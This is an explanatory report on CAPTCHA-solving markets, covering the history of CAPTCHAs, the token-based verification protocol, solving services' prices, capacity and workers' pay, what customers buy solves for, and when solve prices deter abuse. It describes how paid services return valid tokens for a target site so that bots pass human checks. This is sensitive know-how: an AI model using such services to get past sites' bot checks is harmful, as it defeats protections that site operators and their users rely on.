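# CAPTCHA-Solving Markets and the Future of Human Verification

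## CAPTCHAs and the services that solve them

A CAPTCHA is an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Websites place one in front of actions that a program could otherwise repeat thousands of times an hour, such as opening email accounts, trying stolen passwords or buying concert tickets. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) traces the technique to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista began showing distorted text to anyone who submitted a web page for indexing.

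People have earned money by solving CAPTCHAs for bots since at least 2006. Solving services return solved CAPTCHAs for a fee, using paid workers, software or both. Because anyone can buy from them, a CAPTCHA seldom keeps out a paying attacker completely. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) therefore judged CAPTCHAs in economic terms in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, the first detailed measurement of this trade. They compared the market price of a solution with the value of whatever the CAPTCHA protects. The same comparison works for the checks that sites now adopt in place of CAPTCHAs, provided it also includes the privacy and access that honest visitors lose.

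### The definition and the bet behind it

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, formally defined a CAPTCHA as a program that sets and marks a test that most people can pass but no current program can. Nobody can prove that programs will fail such a test because, as they put it, the human brain is itself a program that passes. So they followed cryptography, where designers assume that some problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is beyond any attacker and build on that assumption. The paper assumed that an attacker has no better AI than the AI research community.

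Formally, a test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if any program that passes with probability greater than η could be used as a component in solving a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it well enough and fast enough, and the researchers who work on it agree that such a program would be difficult to find. The test's code must also be public. An attacker may know everything about the test except the random choices made for each visitor, so a test that depends on a secret stock of pictures or sentences does not qualify.

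Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win because either the test works and sites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They knew that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually, but argued that this need not make CAPTCHAs useless. A site needs its answer within moments, so a program invented later can't change the results of past tests, whereas a future code-breaker can read old encrypted messages. Once a program solves one problem, the site can switch to another. It can also repeat a test on which people still do slightly better than programs. A program that passes one time in ten passes twice in a row only one time in a hundred.

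The definition, including its repetition argument, only distinguishes people from programs. It offers no protection when a person solves the test on a program's behalf, and repeating the test gives a solving service's human workers another puzzle to complete for pay.

### From distorted text to scores

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs came first and dominated for more than a decade. Yahoo used a test designed by von Ahn's group to stop bots from registering email accounts in bulk. reCAPTCHA started in 2007, and Google bought it in 2009. It showed two words at a time, one with a known answer, and used the visitor's reading of the other to help transcribe text that software had failed to recognise.

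By 2014 Google no longer trusted distorted-text CAPTCHAs. In *Are you a robot?* (2014), Shet, a product manager for reCAPTCHA, reported that AI could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. The replacement, now known as reCAPTCHA v2, opens with a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Software analyses how the visitor behaves before, during and after the click, and shows an image puzzle, such as picking out every photograph of a cat, only if it is still in doubt. Among early adopters, Shet reported, over 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and over 80% on the game shop Humble Bundle got through without a puzzle. Other companies built picture tests in which the visitor rotates an object or drags a slider.

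Score-based checks drop the puzzle and instead rate the visitor's browser, account and behaviour. *Introducing reCAPTCHA v3* (Liu, 2018) presented a version that returns a score from 0.0, very likely a bot, to 1.0, very likely a legitimate visitor. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* guide suggests 0.5 as the starting threshold. The site decides what to do with visitors who score below the threshold. A ticket seller, for example, might let high scorers go straight to payment and email low scorers a code first.

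Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, followed with Turnstile in 2022. According to Tatoris, Wolters and colleagues, in *Announcing Turnstile, a user-friendly, privacy-preserving alternative to CAPTCHA*, it runs a changing set of small tests inside the browser. Some make the browser do a small amount of computation, and others look for quirks that reveal automation. On recent Apple devices, it can also ask Apple to vouch for the hardware. Cloudflare markets Turnstile as an alternative to CAPTCHAs, and both it and reCAPTCHA v3 fall outside the 2003 definition because their providers keep the methods largely secret.

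Estimates of how common each kind of CAPTCHA is vary with the survey and its method. *C-FRAME*, by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than 12% of the leading websites with CAPTCHAs still used text. For the newer kinds, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, searched the code of 350,174 landing pages, drawn from a February 2026 list of the most visited sites, for the scripts of four services. They found at least one on 35,786 pages, about a tenth. The true figure is higher because the crawl did not reach login and checkout pages, where CAPTCHAs usually appear. In its own 2026 survey, the web-scraping company Zyte detected CAPTCHAs on 22.5% of sites and found a very different split between providers.

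| Provider | Share in the crawl by Ousat and colleagues | Share in Zyte's survey |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 92% (v3 67%, v2 25%) | 49.4% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 5% | 39.4% |
| hCaptcha | 3% | 1.9% |
| GeeTest | not counted | 7.7% |
| Arkose Labs | not counted | 1.5% |

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. The academic crawl looked for a provider's script in the page a site returned, whereas Zyte recorded what its crawler encountered, which 96% of the time was a CAPTCHA on the first request. Cloudflare can put Turnstile in front of a whole site, so a commercial crawler would run into it constantly. Zyte also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells web-scraping tools. Neither count shows how many sites act on the result, since a site may load reCAPTCHA v3 without using its scores.

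### How a site checks a visitor

Puzzle or no puzzle, the exchange between site, visitor and provider follows one pattern. Nguyen and colleagues compared the documentation of six CAPTCHA products and found the same protocol in all of them. For a seller of concert tickets it runs like this:

1. The seller registers with a CAPTCHA provider and receives two keys. The site key is public and identifies the seller's site. The secret key stays on the seller's server.
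2. The seller adds the provider's script to the sales page. When a fan opens the page, the script sends the site key to the provider and starts collecting signals such as mouse movements.
3. The provider may return a puzzle, which the fan solves. With a score-based check the fan just presses "buy".
4. The script sends the provider the collected signals and any answer. The provider reaches a verdict, keeps it, and gives the fan's browser a token, a string of characters that stands for the verdict without revealing it.
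5. The browser submits the order, with seat, card details and token together.
6. The seller's server sends the token and the secret key to the provider and gets the verdict back. The seller then completes the sale, refuses it or adds another check.

The provider sends the browser a token instead of the score because visitors control their browsers, and a dishonest one could change the score before it reached the seller.

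According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a reCAPTCHA token lasts two minutes and a site can verify it only once. Cloudflare's *Validate the token* allows five minutes and a single use, although Cloudflare's network takes time to register that a token has been used. The company aims to reject at least 99% of repeats that arrive five seconds or more after the first check. These limits stop a bot from solving one CAPTCHA and using it for a thousand orders, but they do much less to stop it from using a token that someone else obtained a few seconds ago. Google's reply to the seller gives the time of the challenge and the name of the site where it was solved, but has no field identifying the visitor.

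### The two sides of a solving service

Most of what researchers know about the structure of CAPTCHA-solving services comes from joining them. Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services and signed up as workers at two job sites. They found a two-sided market in which a retail front sells solutions to customers through a website and a software interface, while a separate job site recruits workers and gives them challenges. The business in the middle keeps the difference between the customer's price and the worker's wage.

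"Re: CAPTCHAs – Understanding CAPTCHA-Solving Services in an Economic Context" traces one order through the service DeCaptcher, whose job site was called PixProfit. The customer was a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk, but an order from a ticket bot would have followed the same steps. When the program met a CAPTCHA, it sent a copy of the image to DeCaptcher, which placed it in a queue. PixProfit then showed the image to a worker, who typed the answer. The answer went back through PixProfit and DeCaptcher to the program, which entered it and completed the registration.

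Customers paid in advance and were not charged for wrong answers. Some services screened new customers. Antigate, one of the cheapest, would not open an account until the visitor typed the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic. Many customers came through spamming and account-creation programs with a solving service built in, and one service's owner told the researchers that these software partners brought in most of his revenue. Workers used a separate job site, which showed them an image, a text box and a running count of their solutions and earnings. PixProfit tested new workers on challenges with known answers. Accurate workers got more to do when business was slow, and inaccurate ones lost their accounts.

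Outsiders had trouble telling which CAPTCHA-solving service belonged to which job site. The researchers felt sure of only two pairings, DeCaptcher with PixProfit and Antigate with Kolotibablo. A third service, BeatCaptchas, appeared to be reselling DeCaptcher's work, since the two gave identical error messages.

This structure has outlasted the text CAPTCHA. Antigate, also called Anti-Captcha, and Kolotibablo were both still in business when Nguyen and colleagues examined six services more than a decade later. Customers can't copy a modern CAPTCHA and send it off as an image, so they now send the target page's site key and address, and the service returns a token. The worker's software makes the worker appear to the CAPTCHA provider to be on the target page. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by ordering solutions for their own test page. They received valid tokens, but the page recorded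 no visits. Some services now also try software first. According to Rijo, 2Captcha keeps human workers as a fallback for automated recognition.

The newer method has a drawback for the services because it reveals the target site to the worker's software. Nguyen and colleagues used this to study the trade, posing as workers at two services for 92 days and logging 425,257 requests against 1,417 sites. About 60% of the requests were for Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Others were attempts to get tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil.

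### Three questions in one check

A fan buying a ticket may have to pass "human verification", which covers at least three separate questions: whether a person is present, whether that person is distinct from the other account holders, and whether the seller permits the action.

The confusion between checking that a user is human and checking that each person acts only once goes back to the founding paper on CAPTCHAs. Its first example is a 1999 online poll about the best graduate school in computer science. Students at MIT and Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that flooded the poll with more than 20,000 votes each. Von Ahn and colleagues concluded that such a poll needs to admit only humans. It also needs to limit each person to one vote, which a CAPTCHA does not do. The poll recorded internet addresses to prevent repeat voting, but the programs got around this.

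A CAPTCHA tests whether a person is present. Even when it works as designed, a paid worker can pass it, because the worker is a person. A ticket seller can therefore learn from a CAPTCHA that a human took part, but not whether that human wants a ticket.

A limit of six tickets per buyer depends on each buyer using only one account. In August 2025 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued the ticket broker Key Investment Group for getting round Ticketmaster's purchase limits. According to *FTC sues ticket reseller, saying it illegally exceeded purchase limits* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), the complaint alleged that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a single Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit. Six tickets on each of 49 accounts would be 294, so the broker could have bought the 273 without any account exceeding the limit.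 The FTC said the broker bought at least 379,776 tickets over fourteen months.

The trade publication PYMNTS reported that Key Investment Group denied ever using bots. If that is true, a perfect CAPTCHA would have correctly passed all of those purchases, since a person was present each time. The seller needed to know that the 49 account holders were not 49 different people, which a CAPTCHA does not check.

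Sellers decide who may buy, and they may allow sales that their published rules forbid, even when they know who is buying. In a separate suit against Ticketmaster and its parent company Live Nation, the FTC alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its limits. Inside Privacy's *FTC sues Live Nation and Ticketmaster for deceptive pricing tactics* reports that an internal review had found five brokers in control of 6,345 accounts.

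A site may want to admit an AI agent, a system that operates a browser to carry out a task for someone, even though no human is present. For example, a fan might send an agent to buy two tickets the moment a sale opens. The agent is acting for one buyer who is well within the purchase limit, and some sellers will want the sale. Google reorganised reCAPTCHA around this possibility in April 2026. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) describes a platform that lets sites set rules to allow or block agents by identity and risk score. A separate QR code challenge brings in a human when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent.

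## What a solve costs and how many the market can supply

A website cannot tell a hired solver from a real customer, so the protection a CAPTCHA gives depends largely on what the solver costs. Motoyama and colleagues measured that cost between September 2009 and February 2010. They kept buying from some of the eight services for as long as 133 days, and recorded how many answers were right, how quickly they arrived and how many a service could supply at once. Later researchers have reported newer prices, workers' pay and what customers want solved.

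### Prices, accuracy and speed

Services quote prices in US dollars per 1,000 solved challenges, and the eight services charged between $1 and $20. To compare them, the researchers collected about 7,500 distorted-text CAPTCHAs from each of 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. Every five minutes, they sent one CAPTCHA to all the services simultaneously and timed the answers.

The researchers had no list of correct answers, so they treated the most common answer among the services as correct. If two answers tied for first place, they marked every answer for that image wrong. They read 1,025 of the images themselves and agreed with this method on 940, about 92%. The error rates in the table are therefore approximate.

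| Service | Price per thousand | Requests answered | Wrong answers (median) | Response time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigate | $1.00 | 98% | 12.4% | 9.6 seconds |
| CaptchaBot | $1.00 | 80% | 13.3% | 12.8 seconds |
| DeCaptcher | $2.00 | 86% | 10.3% | 17.1 seconds |
| CaptchaBypass | $5.00 | 89% | 13.4% | 15.9 seconds |
| BeatCaptchas | $6.00 | 91% | 10.3% | 17.3 seconds |
| BypassCaptcha | $6.50 | 99% | 19.9% | 14.1 seconds |
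| CaptchaGateway | $6.60 | 95% | 11.9% | 21.3 seconds |
| ImageToText | $20.00 | 92% | 11.3% | 9.4 seconds |

At every service except BypassCaptcha, 86–89% of answers were correct. The median answer across all eight services took 14 seconds, and three quarters arrived within 20 seconds, soon enough for most websites. Accuracy varied by CAPTCHA, with a median error rate of 5% for PayPal's, 28% for reCAPTCHA's and 57% for those of the Chinese video site Youku, which workers may rarely have seen.

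The more expensive services were little better than the cheap ones. ImageToText charged twenty times as much as Antigate but was about as fast and accurate. Some expensive services kept their customers through deals with the makers of spamming software. SENuke, a program for spamming blogs and forums, came with BypassCaptcha and BeatCaptchas built in. GYC Automator, which opened email accounts in bulk, had a similar arrangement with a service that charged over $20. An independent developer then wrote a plug-in that connected GYC Automator to DeCaptcher and cut the cost of a solve by more than 90%. CaptchaBypass and CaptchaGateway both closed during the study, and the researchers suspected that cheaper rivals had driven them out.

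### The effective price

A wrong answer is useless to a customer, and so is a right answer that arrives too late. Motoyama and colleagues therefore adjusted each service's price for the share of its answers that a customer could use:

effective price = price per thousand ÷ share of answers that are correct and arrive in time

In one example, a customer wants to open 1,000 accounts on a site that allows 30 seconds for each CAPTCHA. The service charges $2 per thousand answers, and 70% of its answers are correct and on time. The customer needs about 1,430 answers to get 1,000 usable ones, so the effective price is $2 ÷ 0.70 = $2.86 per thousand usable answers.

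This is an upper limit, because the services did not charge for wrong answers. In the example, the customer would pay $2 if all the unusable answers were wrong and the full $2.86 if they were all correct but late.

The best service depended on the time limit. When a site allowed more than 25 seconds, Antigate and CaptchaBot were the cheapest. Below that, Antigate was better value than CaptchaBot because its answers came sooner. If a customer needed answers within eight seconds, ImageToText at $20 was better value than DeCaptcher at $2, because so few of DeCaptcher's answers arrived that quickly.

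A site can't raise the effective price of a solve by allowing less time without also stopping many honest visitors, as Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the study, explained in a comment on an article by the security blog Krebs on Security (2012). If honest visitors take 15 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, a 30-second limit lets nearly all of them through. Paid solvers are probably at least as quick, and a round trip between the US west coast and China adds only about a fifth of a second, so they would usually meet the same limit.

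Modern CAPTCHAs put even less time pressure on the solver. Google's two-minute limit on a reCAPTCHA token starts when it issues the token, after the worker has finished. For *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023), Jin, Huang and colleagues ordered solutions from five services every five minutes for a day. Image puzzles usually took 20–40 seconds, longer than distorted text had taken in 2010, but success rates reached 90% in most cases. At a 90% success rate, a price of $2 works out to $2.22 for the same number of correct solutions.

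Averages like these can hide large differences between services. *Demystifying the Underground Ecosystem of Account Registration Bots* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of five services on text CAPTCHAs from 32 websites, mostly Chinese, using 100 images from each site and checking the answers by hand. In all but 10 of the 160 combinations of site and service, at least half the answers were right. On one site, the best service got 81% right and the worst got none. A customer there would have paid the best service about 23% more than its list price for each correct answer, and would have got no usable answers from the worst.

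### How many solves the services can supply

Motoyama and colleagues measured the capacity of five services by sending bursts of requests and increasing the load to find the point at which each began to refuse work. DeCaptcher and CaptchaBot each solved 14–15 CAPTCHAs a second, BeatCaptchas 8 and BypassCaptcha 4. Antigate solved 27–41 a second and still refused very few requests with 1,536 programs submitting CAPTCHAs at once. The researchers stopped there because of the cost.

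The researchers estimated the number of workers from the solving rate. If each CAPTCHA takes 10–13 seconds, a service that solves 41 a second needs 410–533 people working at once. Antigate therefore had at least 400–500 workers available, and DeCaptcher and CaptchaBot had 130–200 each. Two years later, according to Krebs on Security, Antigate told its customers that it usually had 500–1,000 workers online, which fits the estimate.

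Motoyama and colleagues estimated the industry's total capacity to be on the order of a million CAPTCHAs a day. That averages about 12 a second, less than half Antigate's slowest rate in the tests. If the services could keep up their burst rates all day, capacity would be several million a day.

Supply was tighter at busy hours. Antigate and DeCaptcher let customers bid above the standard price to be served first. During one busy period, at 5 p.m. Pacific time, DeCaptcher solved 8 CAPTCHAs a second for the researchers at its standard $2 and, a few minutes later, 18 a second at $5. At Antigate, bidding $1 over the standard price improved the service, but higher bids did not improve it further. The researchers saw no matching rise in workers' pay and concluded that the services kept the extra money. The higher bids probably moved a customer up the queue without bringing in more workers.

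The daily cycle was still there in 2023. Jin and colleagues recorded three services' published workload figures once a minute for a day. Anti-Captcha (formerly Antigate) had far fewer workers between 18:00 and midnight UTC, when it is night in south-east Asia, and demand peaked during the same hours. Even so, the researchers saw no sign that any service had run out of capacity, although BestCaptchaSolver was often slow.

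Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2019) identified 152 solving services in *Towards understanding the security of modern image captchas and underground captcha-solving services*. Some may resell the work of others, as BeatCaptchas seemed to do in 2010, so the number of separate workforces is probably smaller.

A new kind of puzzle can interrupt supply for a while. Asirra, a CAPTCHA from Microsoft, showed visitors 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. Microsoft began using it on its Club Bing site on 8 December 2009. By 17 January 2010, a little over five weeks later, DeCaptcher was selling Asirra solutions for $4 per thousand, twice its usual price. Motoyama and colleagues tried the new service and got 696 correct answers out of 1,494, with a median time of 39 seconds. A customer who paid for every answer, right or wrong, would have paid about $8.60 per thousand correct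 ones, nearly four times as much as for DeCaptcher's ordinary work.

The researchers also made their own version of Asirra, with instructions in four languages, and sent it to services that had never offered to solve such a puzzle. ImageToText's workers solved 40% over 12 days and made fewer mistakes over time. BeatCaptchas solved 20%, and the other services, excluding DeCaptcher, solved less than 7%. A new puzzle can therefore raise an attacker's costs considerably, but in Asirra's case a service began to support it once demand made that worthwhile.

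### The workers and their pay

The earliest advertisement for a full-time solver that Motoyama and colleagues found dates from 2006 and drew bids of about $10 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Advertisers on freelancing sites still offered as much as $10 in 2007. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008, $1 by mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, when some workers accepted $0.50. Anyone who can read and type can do the job, so employers moved it from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam in search of cheaper labour. Competition between services also pushed pay down. In December 2009 the job site typethat.biz told its workers that its prices were too high to attract enough CAPTCHAs and cut their pay from $1 to $0.75.

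To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made CAPTCHAs that were easy only for people who knew a particular language. Each showed three numbers written as words, such as "uno dos tres", with instructions in the same language, and the worker had to type the digits. They sent 222 of these in each of 21 languages to the six services still open in January 2010. A guess would be right about once in 500 tries. No service got more than 62% right in English. Five of the six did about as well or better in Chinese, and Antigate's workers also solved 24% of the Russian ones.

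The researchers then sent an image that read "Enter the current time", translated into 14 languages. Most workers typed the instruction back, but 1,583 gave a time, and 78% of those times matched the time zone that covers China. The workers who understood the instruction may not be typical of the rest, but the owner of one service, whom the researchers call Mr. E, independently told them that he hired in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam.

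Krebs on Security described the job at Kolotibablo, Antigate's job site, in January 2012. A worker needed an account with WebMoney, an online currency, to receive pay. The software beeped before each new CAPTCHA and expected an answer within 10 seconds. It showed workers their average speed and projected weekly earnings, and usually gave them only a few seconds between puzzles. At six a minute, someone who worked for eight hours without a pause would solve 2,880. The same calculation works for other years:

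| Job site and year | Pay per thousand | Solves in eight hours | Pay for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolotibablo, 2010 | $0.50–0.75 | 2,880 | $1.44–2.16 |
| Kolotibablo, 2012 | $0.35–1.00 | 2,880 | $1.01–2.88 |
| 2Captcha, 2023, text | $0.26 | 2,880 | $0.75 |
| 2Captcha, 2023, image puzzles | $1.00 | 720–1,440 | $0.72–1.44 |

Jin and colleagues collected the 2023 pay rates from 2Captcha's own statistics. The last row assumes 20–40 seconds per puzzle, the response times they measured. Those times include any wait in the queue, so a fast worker might earn somewhat more. But every row assumes a constant supply of work, which few workers can count on.

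Actual earnings in 2010 were close to these estimates. Kolotibablo reported that its 100 best-paid workers earned an average of $106.31 a month as of 1 December 2009. The site then reduced its bonuses, and a month later the average was $47.32, or about $1.60 a day. Motoyama and colleagues compared this with the wages of low-paid textile workers in Asia. Ordinary workers presumably earned less. Some of the top accounts may also have belonged to several people, because Kolotibablo encouraged workers to recruit others to work under their accounts.

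Antigate told its customers that most of their money went to workers in the poorest parts of the world and paid for food and clothes. But Mr. E, who ran a mid-priced service, said that half of his revenue was profit, about a tenth went to servers and bandwidth, and he divided the remaining 40% or so between his workers and the software makers who sent him customers.

Motoyama and colleagues interviewed an owner, Krebs on Security relied on what Kolotibablo and Antigate told their users, and Jin and colleagues used published statistics. None of them interviewed workers. Their evidence on pay is fairly good, but it doesn't show how many hours people work, whether they have other jobs or how reliably the services pay them.

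A spammer could in theory get CAPTCHAs solved for free by making visitors to a pornography site solve one before they can see the next picture, and a few criminals have tried variations of this. Savage, in the same discussion on Krebs on Security, argued that it makes no business sense because a thousand solves were worth about $1, while the site's owner could sell visits to other sites for $2–3 per thousand, and the CAPTCHAs would drive visitors away.

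### Prices from 2010 to 2026

Retail prices fell quickly in the trade's first years and have since changed little in dollar terms.

| Date | Source | Challenges | Price per thousand | Workers' pay per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Motoyama and colleagues | Text | $1–20, commonly $2 | $0.50–1.00 |
| January 2012 | Krebs on Security | Text, at Antigate | $0.70–1.00 | $0.35–1.00 |
| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | Text | $0.40–1.39 | $0.26 |
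| 2023 | Jin and colleagues | Image puzzles and score-based checks | $0.60–3.99 | $1.00 for image puzzles |
| About 2024 | Nguyen and colleagues | Image puzzles and score-based checks | $1–4 | not reported |
| July 2026 | Ousat and colleagues | All types, at seven services | $0.10–5.00 | not reported |

These are list prices and do not account for wrong or late answers. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of CAPTCHA, also describes prices as stable at $1–4, but it takes that range from earlier papers.

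The price of solving text CAPTCHAs has fallen, although the overall price range has held steady. Antigate charged $1 for them in 2010, and in 2023, under its new name, Anti-Captcha, it charged $0.70. US consumer prices rose by about 40% in between, so the real price fell by about half. The newer puzzles cost more. In 2023 Anti-Captcha charged $0.95–2 for reCAPTCHA v2 and $3 for FunCaptcha, a family of puzzles from Arkose Labs that includes rotating a picture until it is upright. The overall range held steady partly because customers moved from text CAPTCHAs to these more expensive puzzles.

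The newer puzzles also take longer to solve, and their price has not risen to match. At Antigate's median response time of 9.6 seconds, a thousand text CAPTCHAs took about 2.7 hours, so a customer paid roughly 37 cents an hour. A thousand image puzzles at 30 seconds each take 8.3 hours, which works out to 11–24 cents an hour at Anti-Captcha's 2023 price for reCAPTCHA v2, before adjusting for inflation. Response time only roughly approximates working time, but the drop is large.

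Several things could explain why harder puzzles did not push prices up further:

- **There were more workers than jobs.** In 2010 people looking for solving work on freelancing forums greatly outnumbered the services recruiting. Services could therefore ask for longer work without paying much more, and the 2Captcha figures suggest that a day's pay has fallen.
- **A puzzle that is harder for software need not be slower for a person.** hCaptcha lets a site choose the difficulty of its puzzles. Jin and colleagues varied the setting and found that it had little effect on the services' speed or success rate.
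- **Some checks have no puzzle.** With reCAPTCHA v3 the customer pays for a worker whom Google scores as likely to be human. Some services charged more for workers with higher scores, and 2Captcha's price ranged from $1.45 to $2.99.
- **Software competes with the workers.** CapSolver, which advertises that it uses only AI, charged $0.80 for reCAPTCHA in 2023, when 2Captcha charged up to $2.99.

These sources do not show how much each factor mattered. In real terms, an attacker paid less per solve in 2023 than in 2010 on sites that still used text CAPTCHAs, and only modestly more for most of the newer checks.

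### What customers pay to have solved

The best evidence on demand is the log of 425,257 requests that Nguyen and colleagues collected while posing as workers in 2023. They ran the worker software of two services, 2Captcha and 9kw, on four accounts. To record each target's web address without helping the attack, their system altered the site key in each job before the software used it, so the CAPTCHA provider returned an error and the software moved on to the next job.

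Three of the researchers then investigated what the attackers wanted. They excluded organisations that had received fewer than five requests, which left 98.6% of all requests. For the remaining organisations, they visited the pages, searched for bots written for each site and looked for news reports of abuse. They identified 34 uses in four groups but could not explain about 8,000 requests.

| Group | Requests | Share of explained requests | Largest uses |
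|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and scams | 327,242 | 79% | Social media accounts (276,809), gaming accounts (30,153), dating profiles (10,395) |
| Abuse | 66,549 | 16% | Downloading pirated files (24,652), exploiting free trials and coupons (11,345), travel sites (9,668) |
| Harmless or unclear | 9,892 | 2% | Copying government records (7,064), software testing (1,798) |
| Fraud | 8,084 | 2% | Inflating plays on streaming services (5,272), event tickets (1,632), identity fraud (845) |

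Twitter was the main target, with 52% or 60% of all requests, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right. FunCaptcha made up 84% of requests because Twitter used it. reCAPTCHA made up 15% but protected far more of the sites.

Among the smaller uses, 6,739 requests came from bots that claim shifts for drivers on Amazon Flex, a delivery platform. Others tried to book visa appointments for Spain or driving tests in Britain, where slots are scarce enough for people to resell them. A few tried to claim money from class-action settlements shortly before the deadline. The government records came from 79 sites in 11 countries and included court, tax and licensing data. Many of these buyers were probably businesses that wanted public information in bulk.

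Ordinary traders buy solves too. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* describes a promotion tool for sellers on Poshmark, a marketplace for second-hand clothes. Poshmark uses reCAPTCHA to make sure that people, not programs, promote the items. The tool sends those CAPTCHAs to 2Captcha.

Demand for solves on ticket sites came in short bursts when sales opened. In July 2023 the researchers logged 419 requests in a single day for Coldplay concerts on Ticketmaster's European sites, and nearly 900 over two months for Rugby World Cup matches in France. The number of requests is a poor guide to what each use is worth to the attacker, since a few hundred solves may secure tickets that resell at a large profit, while social media accounts created in bulk are worth little each.

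The sample comes from four accounts at two services, so it covers only part of the market, and each service decides which jobs to send to which worker. The researchers skipped every job they received, so their request counts do not show how many an ordinary worker would solve. Mr. E told Motoyama and colleagues in 2010 that five to ten of his thousands of customers produced 75% of his traffic. If demand is still that concentrated, a few large buyers could shift the proportions a great deal from one year to the next.

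The sample does show how little attackers need to spend. At $1–4 per thousand, all the solves that Nguyen and colleagues recorded would have cost customers about $430 to $1,700 in total.

### The size of the market

Gao and colleagues' figure of $4.8–128.1 million a year covers everything bot operators buy to register fake accounts: phone numbers that can receive a confirmation text, solved CAPTCHAs and internet connections that hide the bot's location. Researchers quote it more often than any other figure for the size of the CAPTCHA-solving market alone, as Ousat and colleagues do.

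Gao and colleagues counted about 310,000 phone numbers added each day by 26 services that receive verification texts. A sample of 100 numbers from one service had an average of 2.5 accounts each, which implies 775,000 new accounts a day. They assumed that each account needed one text message, one solved CAPTCHA and one connection, costing 1.7 to 45 cents in total. Multiplying the daily cost of all the accounts by 365 gives the published range.

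CAPTCHAs make up 0.15 cents of the low estimate and 30 cents of the high one. On the same assumptions, the CAPTCHA part of the market is worth between about $0.4 million and $85 million a year. The upper end is hard to believe because 30 cents a solve is $300 per thousand, 75 times the highest price that Nguyen and colleagues found. At $1–4 per thousand, 775,000 solves a day would bring in about $0.3–1.1 million a year.

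Gao and colleagues' total covers only accounts opened with phone numbers from those 26 services, which served mainly Chinese websites. It leaves out logins, ticket sales, data collection and accounts that need no phone number, and Gao and colleagues thought it was too low. As a rough comparison based on Motoyama and colleagues' estimate of capacity, the services of 2010 would together have earned about $0.4–0.7 million a year if they had sold a million solves every day at $1–2 per thousand.

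## When the price of a solve stops an attacker

In 2010 a million solved CAPTCHAs cost as little as $1,000, and Motoyama and colleagues accepted that spammers would treat this as a normal business expense. They still thought CAPTCHAs useful. Paying for each pass reduces every attacker's profit and makes the least profitable abuse not worth the trouble. A CAPTCHA won't keep out every attacker, but it can be enough when a pass is worth less to the attacker than it costs.

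### The condition for deterrence

An attacker loses money on a pass when:

value per action × actions per pass < cost per pass

An action is whatever earns the attacker money, such as sending one spam message or trying one stolen password. Actions per pass is the number of actions an attacker completes before the site requires another check or closes the account. For a CAPTCHA, the cost per pass is the effective price per thousand solves divided by 1,000, so $2 per thousand is 0.2 cents a pass. The break-even point is the cost per pass divided by the value per action. At that number of actions, the revenue from a pass equals its cost.

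Motoyama and colleagues calculated when the price of a solve would stop a spammer who advertises medicines by email from free webmail accounts. From earlier research, they took a revenue of about $0.00001 per message, or one $100 sale per 10 million messages. At $1 per thousand solves, the CAPTCHA adds $0.001 to the cost of each new account, so the spammer has to send 100 messages from an account to recover that cost. If the email provider closes the account after 50 messages, the spammer loses $0.0005. If the provider closes it after 1,000 messages, the spammer earns ten times the price of the solve.

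The researchers warned against relying on these numbers. The revenue figure came from a single study of spam sent directly from infected computers, which email providers block more often than spam from webmail accounts. They had also heard that delivery through webmail could sell for over 100 times as much. If a webmail message also earned 100 times as much, the revenue from one message would cover the price of the solve.

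| Price per thousand | Break-even at $0.00001 a message | Break-even at $0.001 a message |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (lowest list price, July 2026) | 10 messages | 1 message |
| $1 (Antigate, 2010) | 100 messages | 1 message |
| $4 (top of the range, about 2024) | 400 messages | 4 messages |
| $20 (ImageToText, 2010) | 2,000 messages | 20 messages |

Attackers' other expenses raise the break-even point. In the low estimate by Gao and colleagues, a fake account cost 1.7 cents, of which the CAPTCHA was only 0.15 cents. A spammer earning $0.00001 a message would need to send 1,700 messages to recover the full cost, including 150 to cover the CAPTCHA.

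### Comment spam and stolen accounts

Comment spammers post links on blogs, forums and wikis to attract clicks or to raise a page's position in search results. Motoyama and colleagues thought that a CAPTCHA alone might protect a blog that search engines rank low, because a link there is worth little. They did not estimate what a comment is worth, but if a site requires one solve per comment and solves cost $1–2 per thousand, a comment must earn at least 0.1–0.2 cents to be worth posting.

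Even a weak CAPTCHA can block much of this kind of abuse, as Wikipedia's experience shows. *Fix Wikimedia captchas*, a 2020 task on the public engineering tracker of the organisation that runs Wikipedia, describes a distorted-text test that ordinary text-recognition software could read a third of the time. Yet whenever engineers experimented with switching it off, spam flooded in at once. They estimated that it kept out 66–99% of spambots. Volunteers had to find and block by hand the 2,000–10,000 that still got through each month.

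The task also applies a version of the deterrence condition. Its author put the price of a human solve at about $0.001 and noted that spammers have to earn this back from their edits. Wikimedia could therefore raise spammers' costs with a CAPTCHA that is harder to automate, and cut their earnings with better tools for deleting spam before anyone clicks on it.

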